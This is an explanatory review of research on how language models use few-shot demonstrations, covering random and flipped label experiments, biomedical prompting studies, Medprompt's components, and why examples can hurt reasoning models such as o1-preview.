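In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, demonstrations with randomly drawn labels. They tested the models on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 demonstrations. Each model answered in two ways. The direct method picks the most probable label given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

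Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the examples usually kept most of their gain over a zero-shot prompt, although GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes lowered scores more. In most setups, replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Prompts with only inputs or only labels scored about the same as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the label set, the kind of text and the format. They argued that if learning means capturing the link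 between inputs and labels, their results suggest that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt.

The experiment doesn't support that last step. It can show that a model doesn't need correct pairs for a task it already knows, but not that the model is unable to use them. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so even a model that can learn from examples might ignore the random labels and fall back on what it knew. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are also correct by chance.

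Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid very different results. They varied the share of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy y:

y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ measures how much correct labels matter. Across 17 classification sets it was 0.309 in the main setup, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower the score by about 31 points. On a set of hate-speech posts the slope was 0.815. On some other sets it was close to zero, but these were mostly tasks that the models could barely do, so their scores had little room to fall.

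Yoo and colleagues also measured how much of the gain from demonstrations depends on the labels being correct:

(y_correct − y_random) / (y_correct − y_zero-shot)

Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot, 65% with randomly labelled examples and 70% with correctly labelled ones. Correct labels then account for 5 of the 20 points gained, a ratio of 0.25, and the model gets the other three quarters of the gain even with random labels.

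In a two-label task, Yoo and colleagues' slope of 0.31 implies that random labels lower accuracy by about 15 points, far more than Min and colleagues' average loss. Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Yoo and colleagues relied on the direct method and on accuracy, while some of Min and colleagues' smallest losses came from the channel method, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. Varying the share of correct labels shows how much the pairing of inputs and labels matters on each task, but it can't distinguish a model that learns a wrong rule from one that is merely confused.

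### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

Consistently swapped labels test what a model takes from the examples better than random labels do. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in every demonstration, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", but scored the answers against the original labels. On a two-label task, accuracy stays above 50% if the model relies on its prior knowledge and falls below 50% if it follows the demonstrations.

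With 16 examples per label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy when the labels were correct and 22.5% when they were all flipped, which means it gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time. If it had applied the flipped labels as accurately as the correct ones, it would have scored 9.7%, so it largely adopted the flipped labels. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

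Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels in the examples. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions stayed at or above chance. Instruction tuning doesn't always prevent this, because text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and still followed the flipped labels.

Flipping the labels also has a weakness, because a model could recognise the familiar task and give the opposite answer without learning anything new about the inputs.

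Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no clue to what the labels mean. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion.

Pan and colleagues ran a similar test in the same year. They removed the instructions, used digits as labels, and reassigned the digits for each test item, because even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative". With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, did as well with digits as with ordinary labels. Small models did not improve with more demonstrations.

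With random labels, however, scores hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, was already about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. Task recognition therefore seems to appear even in small models and then level off, while task learning needs a large model and improves with more examples. Pan and colleagues admit that the line between the two isn't sharp. A model given digits as labels might map them back to a distinction it already knows, such as positive and negative, which would be an elaborate form of task recognition.

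Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, avoided this problem by using a task that no model could have met in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. Nearly all the models beat chance, and accuracy rose with more demonstrations. Training may have given a model a general idea of authorship, but it can't have taught the model how these two people write. This is the cleanest evidence in the dispute that demonstrations can teach a new mapping.

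The same study explains why random labels had looked harmless. Accuracy doesn't change when the probability a model assigns to the right answer drops from 90% to 60%, but the logarithm of that probability falls from −0.11 to −0.51. Kossen and colleagues averaged this logarithm over the test items and found that random labels lowered the average for LLaMA 2 70B on all nine tasks they tried. They also point out that the damage grows with longer prompts and larger models, whereas Min and colleagues used 16 demonstrations in most tests and only one model above 20 billion weights.

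But Kossen and colleagues only partly agreed that models learn from examples like any other learner. With flipped labels, their models gave the flipped answer more often than chance, yet they stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations stopped closing the gap. Stating in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped when there were few demonstrations and made no difference when there were many.

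### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments that vary the labels in the examples mostly use small open models, and they confirm that the labels matter. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models with about a billion weights each on classification tasks. Accuracy varied clearly with the share of correct labels, and when three quarters or more of the labels were wrong, adding examples lowered accuracy.

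All seven models also improved at giving consistently flipped answers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Without demonstrations, a model that gives the ordinary label is marked wrong, so its score would rise even if the flipped examples only pushed it towards guessing.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion weights can't learn flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do that, so it would be zero for any model.

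On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight inverted ones, so it followed the inverted examples about half the time. On the two sentiment tasks, one inverted demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Eight may be too few to show the full effect, since Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations on their two-label tasks.

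Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested how the mix of labels in the demonstrations affects accuracy. In the main task, models labelled descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat" after seeing eight demonstrations. The models had up to 8 billion weights and no instruction tuning. When every demonstration had the label "cat", accuracy on the dog descriptions fell to between 0% and 12%. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were.

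Liu then used a mixture of five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this to mean that a model treats the labels in the prompt as the complete list of permitted answers. The numbers fit that interpretation, but the behaviour isn't obviously a failure, because a person who saw eight animals labelled with nonsense words would probably also answer with one.

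The result with a single repeated label is more worrying for medical prompts, because nearest-neighbour selection can choose examples that all have the same label and leave out the label the test item needs. Listing every label in the task definition should reduce the problem, as should combining instruction tuning with a chat layout. With that combination, Llama 3.2 3B still had an 18-point gap between prompts with balanced labels and prompts with identical labels.

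Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Liu read intermediate predictions from the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found the right answer in the middle layers almost every time, even with eight misleading labels. The later layers then replaced it with the label from the prompt. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces task recognition and task learning to different attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Heads for task recognition attend more to the labels of the demonstrations, while heads for task learning attend more to the test item. But task learning in that paper includes choosing the correct label from a familiar set, so these heads aren't necessarily learning new mappings.

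These 2025 and 2026 tests of wrong labels used models with at most 12 billion weights. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that much larger models would follow an unusual rule more readily, but this extrapolates from models now several generations old.

### One relation task with three sets of labels

A small thought experiment shows how the distinction applies in medicine. The task is to label how a drug affects a protein. The prompt contains two demonstrations, "Celecoxib blocked COX-2" and "Metformin switched on AMPK", and the test item is "Imatinib shut down BCR-ABL". The sentences stay the same and only the labels change:

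| Labels | Celecoxib example | Metformin example | Answer from ordinary word meaning | Answer from the demonstrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | inhibits | activates | inhibits | inhibits |
| Arbitrary codes | R1 | R2 | none | R1 |
| Swapped words | activates | inhibits | inhibits | activates |

When a label is a plain word such as "inhibits", a model can reach the correct answer from what it already knows or by learning from the example pairs. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can do the task, but gives no evidence that it learned anything from the pairs. Many medical tasks have descriptive labels like this, and a clear task definition might work as well as the examples.

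With codes, the model still has to understand the sentence, but it can learn what R1 means only from the pairs. Since there are two codes, one correct answer could be luck. A high score over many items, with the codes reassigned each time, would be evidence of task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense. Adding "R1 means that the drug inhibits the protein" to the task definition removes the need for task learning, because the task is again one the model has already learned.

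ChemProt uses codes like these, although a model may have seen them in training. It has six labels, and a single demonstration can show only one. This may be why one demonstration halved LLaMA 2's macro F1 in Chen and colleagues' test. If the model treated the label it had seen as the only permitted answer, it would give correctly formatted answers but score poorly. The published error counts are not enough to tell whether it did.

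When the label words are swapped, the prompt conflicts with their ordinary meanings. Milder conflicts occur in real test sets. BioRED labels the relation between a drug and a disease it treats as "negative correlation", and MedEval labels "lungs are unremarkable" as "ambiguous". The model has to apply the dataset's meaning of the label instead of another reasonable one, and the flipped-label experiments suggest that a few examples may only partly bring this about.

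### Wrong labels in biomedical examples

Few label experiments use medical text. Kossen and colleagues used it in one of their nine tasks, which asked models to judge whether two medical questions were equivalent. Random labels lowered LLaMA 2 70B's average log probability for the right answer by 0.29, so the typical probability fell by about a quarter. The smaller models changed little, but they were hardly better than guessing on this task even with correct labels.

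*PICLe* (Mamooler, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test. Models listed the chemicals, diseases or genes in sentences from five biomedical datasets, including parts of ChemProt and BC5CDR. Each few-shot prompt contained 10 demonstrations chosen by nearest-neighbour selection. The team corrupted the demonstrations in several ways and compared the results with those from a zero-shot prompt. The main model was Mistral 7B, which is now old.

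One demonstration was a sentence about the effect of a drug, written "VIG", on levels of GABA in the brain. The correct list was "GABA, GABA, VIG". The team replaced such lists with:

- chemicals from elsewhere in the dataset
- the whole list from another sentence
- random English words
- words from the same sentence that weren't chemicals

All four changes brought the score below the zero-shot level. Min and colleagues, by contrast, found that even demonstrations with wrong labels usually worked better than none.

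In a second group of changes, the team left the lists unchanged and replaced the chemicals in the sentences with random English words, so that the demonstration mentioned "brain suddy levels" but still listed GABA. Scores stayed close to those with correct demonstrations, even when the words in each sentence were also shuffled. When the lists contained the same random words as the sentences, they dropped slightly but stayed above the zero-shot scores.

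Mamooler and colleagues conclude that the list must keep some connection in meaning with the sentence. A simpler explanation may be that the model learns from the harmful examples to skip chemicals. In all four harmful versions, but in none of the harmless ones, the sentence contains real chemicals that the list leaves out.

Partly wrong lists did much less harm. As long as some correct names remained, scores stayed above the zero-shot level and were often close to those with fully correct lists. Replacing a name with a wrong one lowered scores less than deleting it, presumably because short lists lead a model to find fewer names. For someone labelling examples in a hurry, missed mentions are therefore a bigger concern than the occasional wrong one.

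The results probably differ from those of the earlier experiments because the tasks call for a different kind of answer. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and even a wrong label in an example shows the model one of the options. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) supports this. Its tasks included a set of medical questions, and demonstrations with only wrong labels brought roughly as many answers into the right format and label set as demonstrations with correct labels. When a model has to list names from a text, there is no short list to show, and a wrong answer in an example mostly misleads the model about which names count.

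*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Biomedical NLP* (2024) reports that wrong labels also have a large effect on relation extraction. When a system retrieved labelled examples from ChemProt's training data, its F1 was 86.91 with correct labels and 47.79 when 80% of the labels were wrong. The higher score is unusually good for prompting alone. If the models were also fine-tuned, the drop is weaker evidence of what a model takes from the prompt.

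### When an example supplies the missing fact

Demonstrations can also contain medical facts, which the label experiments don't measure. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025) describes a case where this would have mattered. Some weeks after a risky sexual contact, a patient has psoriasis-like lesions on his trunk, palms and soles, inflamed joints, red eyes and erosions on the penis. The correct answer is Reiter's syndrome, but a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B chose secondary syphilis on the premise that Reiter's syndrome doesn't usually cause such lesions. A doctor who reviewed the answer noted that they are classic signs of it.

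If the prompt had included a solved question describing the skin lesions of another patient with Reiter's syndrome, the model could have matched the two patients and answered correctly. It already had the format, the options and the task, so the example would have helped by supplying the one fact it lacked.

Nearest-neighbour selection makes such a match more likely than random selection does. A random example about kidney stones, for instance, would not have helped with Reiter's syndrome. When an example does match, a correct answer is weaker evidence of the model's internal knowledge, and the score depends partly on what the training questions cover.

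Ferrazzi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of giving a model useful facts from the effect of showing it how to reason. They first built a set of more than 500,000 worked solutions in English, Italian and Spanish. They gave Qwen3-32B each question from the MedQA and MedMCQA training sets, along with the correct answer and related Wikipedia passages, and had it write out reasoning that led to that answer. A program discarded the few solutions that ended with a wrong option.

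They then gave models the same two demonstrations with and without this reasoning. With the most similar training questions as demonstrations, the reasoning raised MedQA accuracy by an average of 9.9 points in English, 7.1 in Italian and 8.0 in Spanish across ten open models. On MedExpQA, a separate exam set with manually checked translations, the average gain was 1.8 points.

Ferrazzi and colleagues repeated the test with random demonstrations on nine of the models. The reasoning still added an average of 4.7 points on MedQA and 2.5 on MedExpQA, and eight of the nine models benefited. They conclude that examples of reasoning help even when they aren't relevant to the test question.

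Comparing the gains directly is misleading, however, because the change to random examples also affects the prompts without reasoning. The full scores give a better picture. For English MedQA, subtracting each published gain from its score gives these accuracies:

| Model | Random, no reasoning | Similar, no reasoning | Random, with reasoning | Similar, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.7% | 49.5% | 51.3% | 62.9% |
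| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 67.1% | 69.1% | 75.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.8% | 77.6% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Average of nine models | 56.5% | 59.6% | 63.8% | 69.0% |

On average, similar examples added 3.0 points without reasoning and 5.2 points with it. The larger gain with reasoning makes sense if the model is partly borrowing facts from the examples, since a worked solution contains much more medicine than a question and an option number. With reasoning, similar examples added about 6 points in both Italian and Spanish. Some of these gains may come from shared wording or subject matter rather than borrowed facts.

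The reasoning accounts for more of the total, at 7.2 points with random examples and 9.4 with similar ones. But the prompts without worked solutions told the model not to give reasoning, while the others told it to reason step by step. Part of the gain could therefore come from letting the model work through the question, whatever the examples contained. A zero-shot prompt that asked for reasoning would have helped to separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the worked solutions.

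The doctors' review also suggests that facts matter. Eleven doctors examined 75 answers from the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and the study identifies limited medical knowledge as the main cause of the model's mistakes, ahead of faulty logic. GPT-4o, which had the highest overall average in the main comparison, gained only 0.5 points on average from similar examples with reasoning, perhaps because it had already learned most of what they contained.

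## Examples with written reasoning, and models that reason without them

A prompt can contain an instruction to reason, examples of reasoning, or both, as in Ferrazzi and colleagues' test. Medical researchers worked on improving the examples in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI then released a model that reasoned at length without the instruction or the examples.

### Two ways to get a chain of thought

With a zero-shot prompt, the usual way to get a chain of thought is to add a line such as "Let's think step by step" and ask for the option letter at the end. In a few-shot prompt, the demonstrations can do this job. Each one has reasoning between the question and the answer, and the model continues the pattern. Here is the earlier warfarin question with one such demonstration:

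```
Which drug reverses an opioid overdose?
(A) Atropine  (B) Naloxone  (C) Protamine  (D) Heparin
Reasoning: Opioids slow breathing by acting on opioid receptors.
Naloxone blocks those receptors, so breathing recovers.
Answer: B

Which vitamin reverses the effect of warfarin?
(A) Vitamin B12  (B) Vitamin C  (C) Vitamin D  (D) Vitamin K
Reasoning:
```

The prompt ends with a slot for reasoning, so the model will normally write some before giving a letter. Ideally, it would write that warfarin stops the body from recycling vitamin K, which the liver needs to make clotting factors, and that the answer is therefore D.

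A model predicts each token from all the text before it, including text it has just written. On a long patient case, it can write down that the potassium is dangerously high before it chooses a drug, and the choice can then depend on that sentence. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the answer, the probability of a whole reply is

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

A model can answer incorrectly because it reasons badly, or it can reason well and still pick the wrong letter. The extra computation before the answer may also help by itself, whatever the reasoning contains. In their o1-preview study, Nori and colleagues cite an experiment in which models improved even when the tokens before the answer were meaningless.

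Larger models tend to gain more from a plain request for reasoning. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 3* (2025), a study of medical reasoning, gives these accuracies on MedQA:

| Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.76% | 91.04% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 78.24% | 83.11% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.58% | 74.46% |
| InternLM2.5, 20 billion | 56.95% | 56.87% |
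| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.79% | 55.06% |
| InternLM2.5, 7 billion | 49.56% | 48.15% |

Size is only part of the explanation, though. On 646 questions from the medical journal JAMA, chain of thought didn't change GPT-4o's score of 63.77% and lowered the large Llama model's score from 59.59% to 57.27%.

### Clinicians' reasoning and the model's own

Singhal and colleagues at Google built Med-PaLM in 2022 using few-shot prompts with chains of thought that a panel of clinicians wrote for complex medical questions. Flan-PaLM, the general model Med-PaLM was built from, reached 67.6% on MedQA with the best of several prompting methods. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% the following year, though some of its answers took up to 44 runs of the model.

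In 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could write the reasoning in place of a clinician. They print both versions for a question about which muscle would help to correct a problem with ribs 4 and 5 in a marathon runner with rib pain. The clinician reasons briefly that, of the four options, only pectoralis minor attaches to the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's version starts with the muscle most involved in breathing out and the fact that it isn't among the options, then explains how pectoralis minor could pull the ribs down while the shoulder blade is fixed.

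GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA when clinicians wrote the reasoning in the five fixed examples and 86.9% when GPT-4 wrote it, a difference of about 40 questions. Nori and colleagues suggest that model-written reasoning may suit the model's strengths and limitations, or that the clinicians' reasoning may contain assumptions that don't hold for other questions.

The gap may simply be due to length. GPT-4's chains were longer than the clinicians' and went in smaller steps, and models tend to imitate the length of their examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model (one without instruction tuning), found that longer reasoning in the demonstrations generally raised base models' scores on maths problems. Clinician-written chains as long as GPT-4's might have closed some of the gap, but the Medprompt study didn't test this.

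### Medprompt, step by step

Medprompt, the method that came out of the 2023 study, combines model-written reasoning with nearest-neighbour selection and voting. It prepares the training questions once:

1. An embedding model turns each training question into a vector.
2. GPT-4 writes reasoning for the question and chooses an answer.
3. A program compares this answer with the official one. If they match, it stores the question, vector, reasoning and answer. If they differ, it discards the question.

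It then handles each test question as follows:

4. The embedding model turns the test question into a vector, and the program retrieves the five stored questions with the highest cosine similarity.
5. The program puts these five questions, with their reasoning and answers, into the prompt.
6. It shuffles the options of the test question, and GPT-4 writes reasoning and an answer.
7. It repeats step 6 until it has five answers, and the most common one wins.

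The check in step 3 removes examples with wrong answers, but it can keep examples where faulty reasoning led to the right answer. Suppose GPT-4 reasons soundly on 80% of the training questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Lucky guesses would then make up 5% of all the questions, so about 6% of the stored examples would contain unreliable reasoning. The check also removes the questions that are hardest for GPT-4, which leaves an easier set of examples.

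The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4 sees the correct answer while it writes. Some passages describe giving it the question and answer together, which would leave little for step 3 to catch. The printed algorithm, in which GPT-4 has to find the answer itself, makes more sense.

The vote in step 7 is a form of self-consistency. The model picks its tokens with some randomness, so five runs can reach an answer by five different routes. What the vote estimates is the answer with the highest probability over all possible chains of reasoning:

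p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Shuffling the options protects the vote against position bias. If a model tends to pick the first option, shuffling spreads those votes across different answers. Because an option's letter changes with the order, the program has to count votes for the option's content, such as "vitamin K", rather than for its letter.

Taking a majority vote over five runs added 2.2 points and brought GPT-4 to 90.2%, so a single run was right about 88% of the time. If each run had an independent 88% chance of being right on every question, the majority would be right about 98.6% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, presumably because the runs mostly fail on the same questions.

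### What each part of Medprompt added

On MedQA, GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a zero-shot prompt, 81.4% with five random demonstrations and 90.2% with Medprompt. Using twenty demonstrations and eleven votes raised the Medprompt score to 90.6%. Results were similar on questions that the team had held out until the end. Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine, and its average gain over zero-shot prompts was 7.1 points on the medical sets and 7.3 on exams in other fields such as law, accounting and nursing.

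The MedQA comparison mixes two versions of GPT-4. A footnote in the o1-preview study by Nori and colleagues attributes the 78.9% and 81.4% to the first release of GPT-4, whereas Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023. Some of the rise to 90.2% may therefore be due to the newer model.

Nori and colleagues added the techniques one at a time to measure what each contributed. Chain of thought added 3.4 points, and few-shot examples and the vote added 2.2 each. These gains total 7.8 points, less than the 11.3-point gap between 78.9% and 90.2%. The change of model and the switch from random to similar examples could each account for some of the remainder.

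The team cautions that the contributions also depend on the order in which it added the parts, because a later technique can only fix errors that the earlier ones left. It chose the order subjectively, based on each technique's complexity. Shapley values, a method from game theory, would be fairer because they average each part's gain over every possible order, but computing them requires testing every combination of parts. The team left that for later work and calls its figures reasonable approximations.

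### Medprompt's parts on a small model

*Small Model Syndrome*, the study that found zero-shot reasoning to be the best prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, repeated most of Medprompt's parts on MedQA. Its scores show how much the order can matter:

| Examples in the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.39% | 64.03% |
| Five random | 41.66% | 60.73% |
| Five similar | not tested | 61.30% |
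| One similar | not tested | 57.22% |

Adding random examples first lowers the score by 5.7 points, and then adding reasoning raises it by 19.1. In the other order, reasoning raises the score by 16.6 points and the examples lower it by 3.3. The Shapley values are the averages over both orders, 17.9 points for reasoning and −4.5 for the examples.

Voting over shuffled options transferred well, raising the zero-shot reasoning score from 62.8% to 64.8% on a subset of 500 questions, about the same gain as in Medprompt. Similar examples did barely better than random ones, and a single similar example did worst of all the prompts with reasoning. The paper's explanation is that small models can't reliably ignore irrelevant details in an example, and that they give a lone example too much weight.

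These results show how the same instruction to reason performs with and without examples, a comparison that Ferrazzi and colleagues left out. This model did worse overall with the examples. However, this is only one small model on one test set, and two details call for caution.

The direct-answer score of 47.39% looks low, since *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 3* reports 61.82% for Llama 3.1 8B without chain of thought. If the lower score includes many replies that the program couldn't parse, much of the apparent gain from reasoning comes from fixing the output format. It is also unclear which questions the study used. The text refers to MedQA's test split, which has 1,273 questions in the US version, but a footnote mentions more than 14,000. A score of 47.39% doesn't correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 1,273.

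### The reversal with o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. It had trained the model to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model reasons in hidden tokens and does so without being instructed to. Nori and colleagues again separated Medprompt into its components and tested them on o1-preview.

With a one-line zero-shot prompt, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo using the whole of Medprompt. Adding five demonstrations significantly lowered o1-preview's average score over three runs. Across all the benchmarks, examples had mixed effects and lowered scores on average. The tailored exam prompt brought small gains, and voting over shuffled answer options helped on every benchmark.

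GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt still outscored o1-preview on some tests, including MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, where it scored 95.8% to o1-preview's 93.6%. The study also reports that Medprompt and voting improved o1-preview's own results on the Japanese licensing exam. That seems to conflict with the harm from examples, but Medprompt includes a vote, which may have outweighed that harm.

At October 2024 prices, running the 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few-shot prompt (88% accuracy), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with o1-preview and five votes (96%). o1-preview had already scored 96.0% with a zero-shot prompt, so the voting can't have added much on this set.

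The researchers also varied how long o1-preview reasoned by changing only the prompt's wording. One version described an emergency and required a quick answer. The other allowed the model as much time as it needed and included a warning that the user would be "very sad" about a hasty mistake. The second version produced many more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise with the number of tokens. The prompt could therefore still influence the model's reasoning, even though the model no longer needed an example to start reasoning.

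In the five-shot template, each question is followed directly by an answer slot with an opening bracket, so the examples apparently contained only answer letters, whereas Medprompt's examples included worked reasoning. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that question-and-letter examples hurt o1-preview on MedQA, but it doesn't show whether examples with worked reasoning would have hurt it too.

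### Why examples might hurt a reasoning model

Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. This explanation would apply to any model that mixes up a patient in an example with the patient in the question.

A second possibility is that the examples conflict with the way the model was trained to reason. A page of short solved questions may lead it to answer differently, and perhaps more briefly, than it otherwise would. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* leaves out demonstrations on harder problems because they can constrain how long a base model reasons.

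The third possible explanation is a score ceiling. If flawed questions cap MedQA scores at around 96%, no prompt can add much. A ceiling could explain why examples didn't help, but not why scores dropped significantly.

An experiment could separate the three by changing the examples and the difficulty of the exam, and counting the reasoning tokens each time:

| Explanation | Unrelated examples | Examples with the model's own long reasoning | A much harder exam |
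|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | less harm than similar ones | still harmful | still harmful |
| Conflict with trained reasoning | harmful, with shorter reasoning | little harm | still harmful |
| Score ceiling | no effect | no effect | examples may help |

Later work has filled in some of these cells, mostly using maths and science questions. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models the best demonstrations they could find. For each test problem, they retrieved similar problems with long, high-quality reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The test problems came from AIME 2025, a maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

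Accuracy fell for all five models on both sets, and it fell further with more examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, three examples lowered it by 4% to 8%. A ceiling effect can't explain the drop, because the models scored far below 100%. A simple mismatch of style can't explain it either, because two of the models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's own output.

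In the printed failures, the example seems to have distracted the model. In one, the test problem and the example both involve the digits 1 to 8. The example splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, which helps solve its own problem. The model copied that step into a question about divisibility by 22, where it doesn't belong. A medical equivalent would be copying a step from a solved case of chest pain caused by a torn aorta when the new patient's similar pain comes from a clot in the lung.

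Wang and colleagues also describe a subtler failure, in which the model doesn't apply a useful strategy shown in the example. In one case, the example lists every forbidden pair of neighbouring seats. The test problem required listing groups of three chairs in the same way, but the model skipped the list and treated the rule as a ban on pairs.

To find where the damage occurs, they added the demonstrations D to the earlier formula:

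p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

They then had the model write its reasoning with the demonstrations in the prompt, removed the demonstrations, and had it answer from the question and the reasoning alone. This replaces the last factor with p(y | x, z). Accuracy rose above the ordinary one-shot score but stayed below the score without demonstrations. So some of the loss in accuracy arose at the answer stage, and the rest probably came through the reasoning.

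The examples could still help if the model processed them first. In a procedure that takes several calls, the model compares the example with the test problem, extracts any method that carries over, and then solves the problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised o1-mini's accuracy by 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA compared with answering directly, partly because the model no longer saw the example when it gave its final answer.

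### A conflicting result, and a weak baseline

In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and concluded that examples with reasoning usually help rather than harm. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% without examples, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five.

They argue that examples help by curbing overthinking. Without examples, the 32-billion-parameter model produced an average of 414 reflections (phrases such as "Wait") per problem. With five examples, it averaged 2.6. But the instruction "Let's think step by step" also cut the average, to 7.8, and accuracy reached only 13.3%. If overthinking had been the main problem, the instruction should have helped almost as much as the examples.

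It seems more likely that the examples made up for a poor set-up. The zero-shot prompt consisted of "Question:", the problem and "Answer:", which is an odd way to prompt a model trained to reason first. On another maths set, many replies contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. The model also always chose its most probable next token, which makes endless repetition more likely, and its 414 reflections on one problem suggest that this happened.

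One model's results support this reading. The Llama-based version, with 8 billion weights, used a different template and scored 36.7% on AIME without examples, far better than the larger versions. Five examples lowered its score to 23.3%. Its scores also fell on two of the easier sets but rose on two others.

Strong models may make little use of examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that reasoning demonstrations mainly help models produce output in the expected format, and that recent strong models tend to ignore the reasoning in them. Better demonstrations, built from the answers of advanced models such as DeepSeek-R1, made no difference.

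*Absurd World* (2026) tests models on everyday situations with changed rules. Few-shot prompts consistently lowered scores in a group that included both reasoning models and ordinary ones, and the researchers weren't sure why. The reasoning models had scored 100% without examples, so adding examples could not have raised their scores.

Together, these results best support distraction as the explanation for maths and science, though scores already near the maximum sometimes hide any benefit from examples. A conflict with trained reasoning is harder to rule out, because a model that copies from an example is also, in a sense, no longer using its own method. For medicine, the decisive test would be to give a reasoning model the kinds of examples in the table above on an exam much harder than MedQA.

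Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, also vary in how much they need examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that recent base models from Alibaba and Nvidia could solve difficult problems without examples, even if most attempts failed. Two others, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did substantially worse without them. Base models in general can therefore no longer be assumed to depend on examples as GPT-3 did.

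### What developers now advise

Developers have revised their advice on including examples with each generation of models, and they don't entirely agree. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek warned that few-shot prompts may hurt its reasoning models and left examples out of its own evaluations.

For its o-series models, the successors of o1-preview, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommends starting with a zero-shot prompt and adding a few examples only if the output has more complex requirements. It advises against telling these models to "think step by step", which is unnecessary and can sometimes make them perform worse. It warns that examples have to match the instructions closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results.

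OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises users to remove repeated examples and keep those that express a real requirement or fix a measured weakness. In OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner prompts improved scores by roughly 10% to 15%. OpenAI had also cut instructions and tool descriptions from those prompts, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of examples. The newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, offers no advice on solved examples, while OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, still presents them as a way to steer a model towards a new task.

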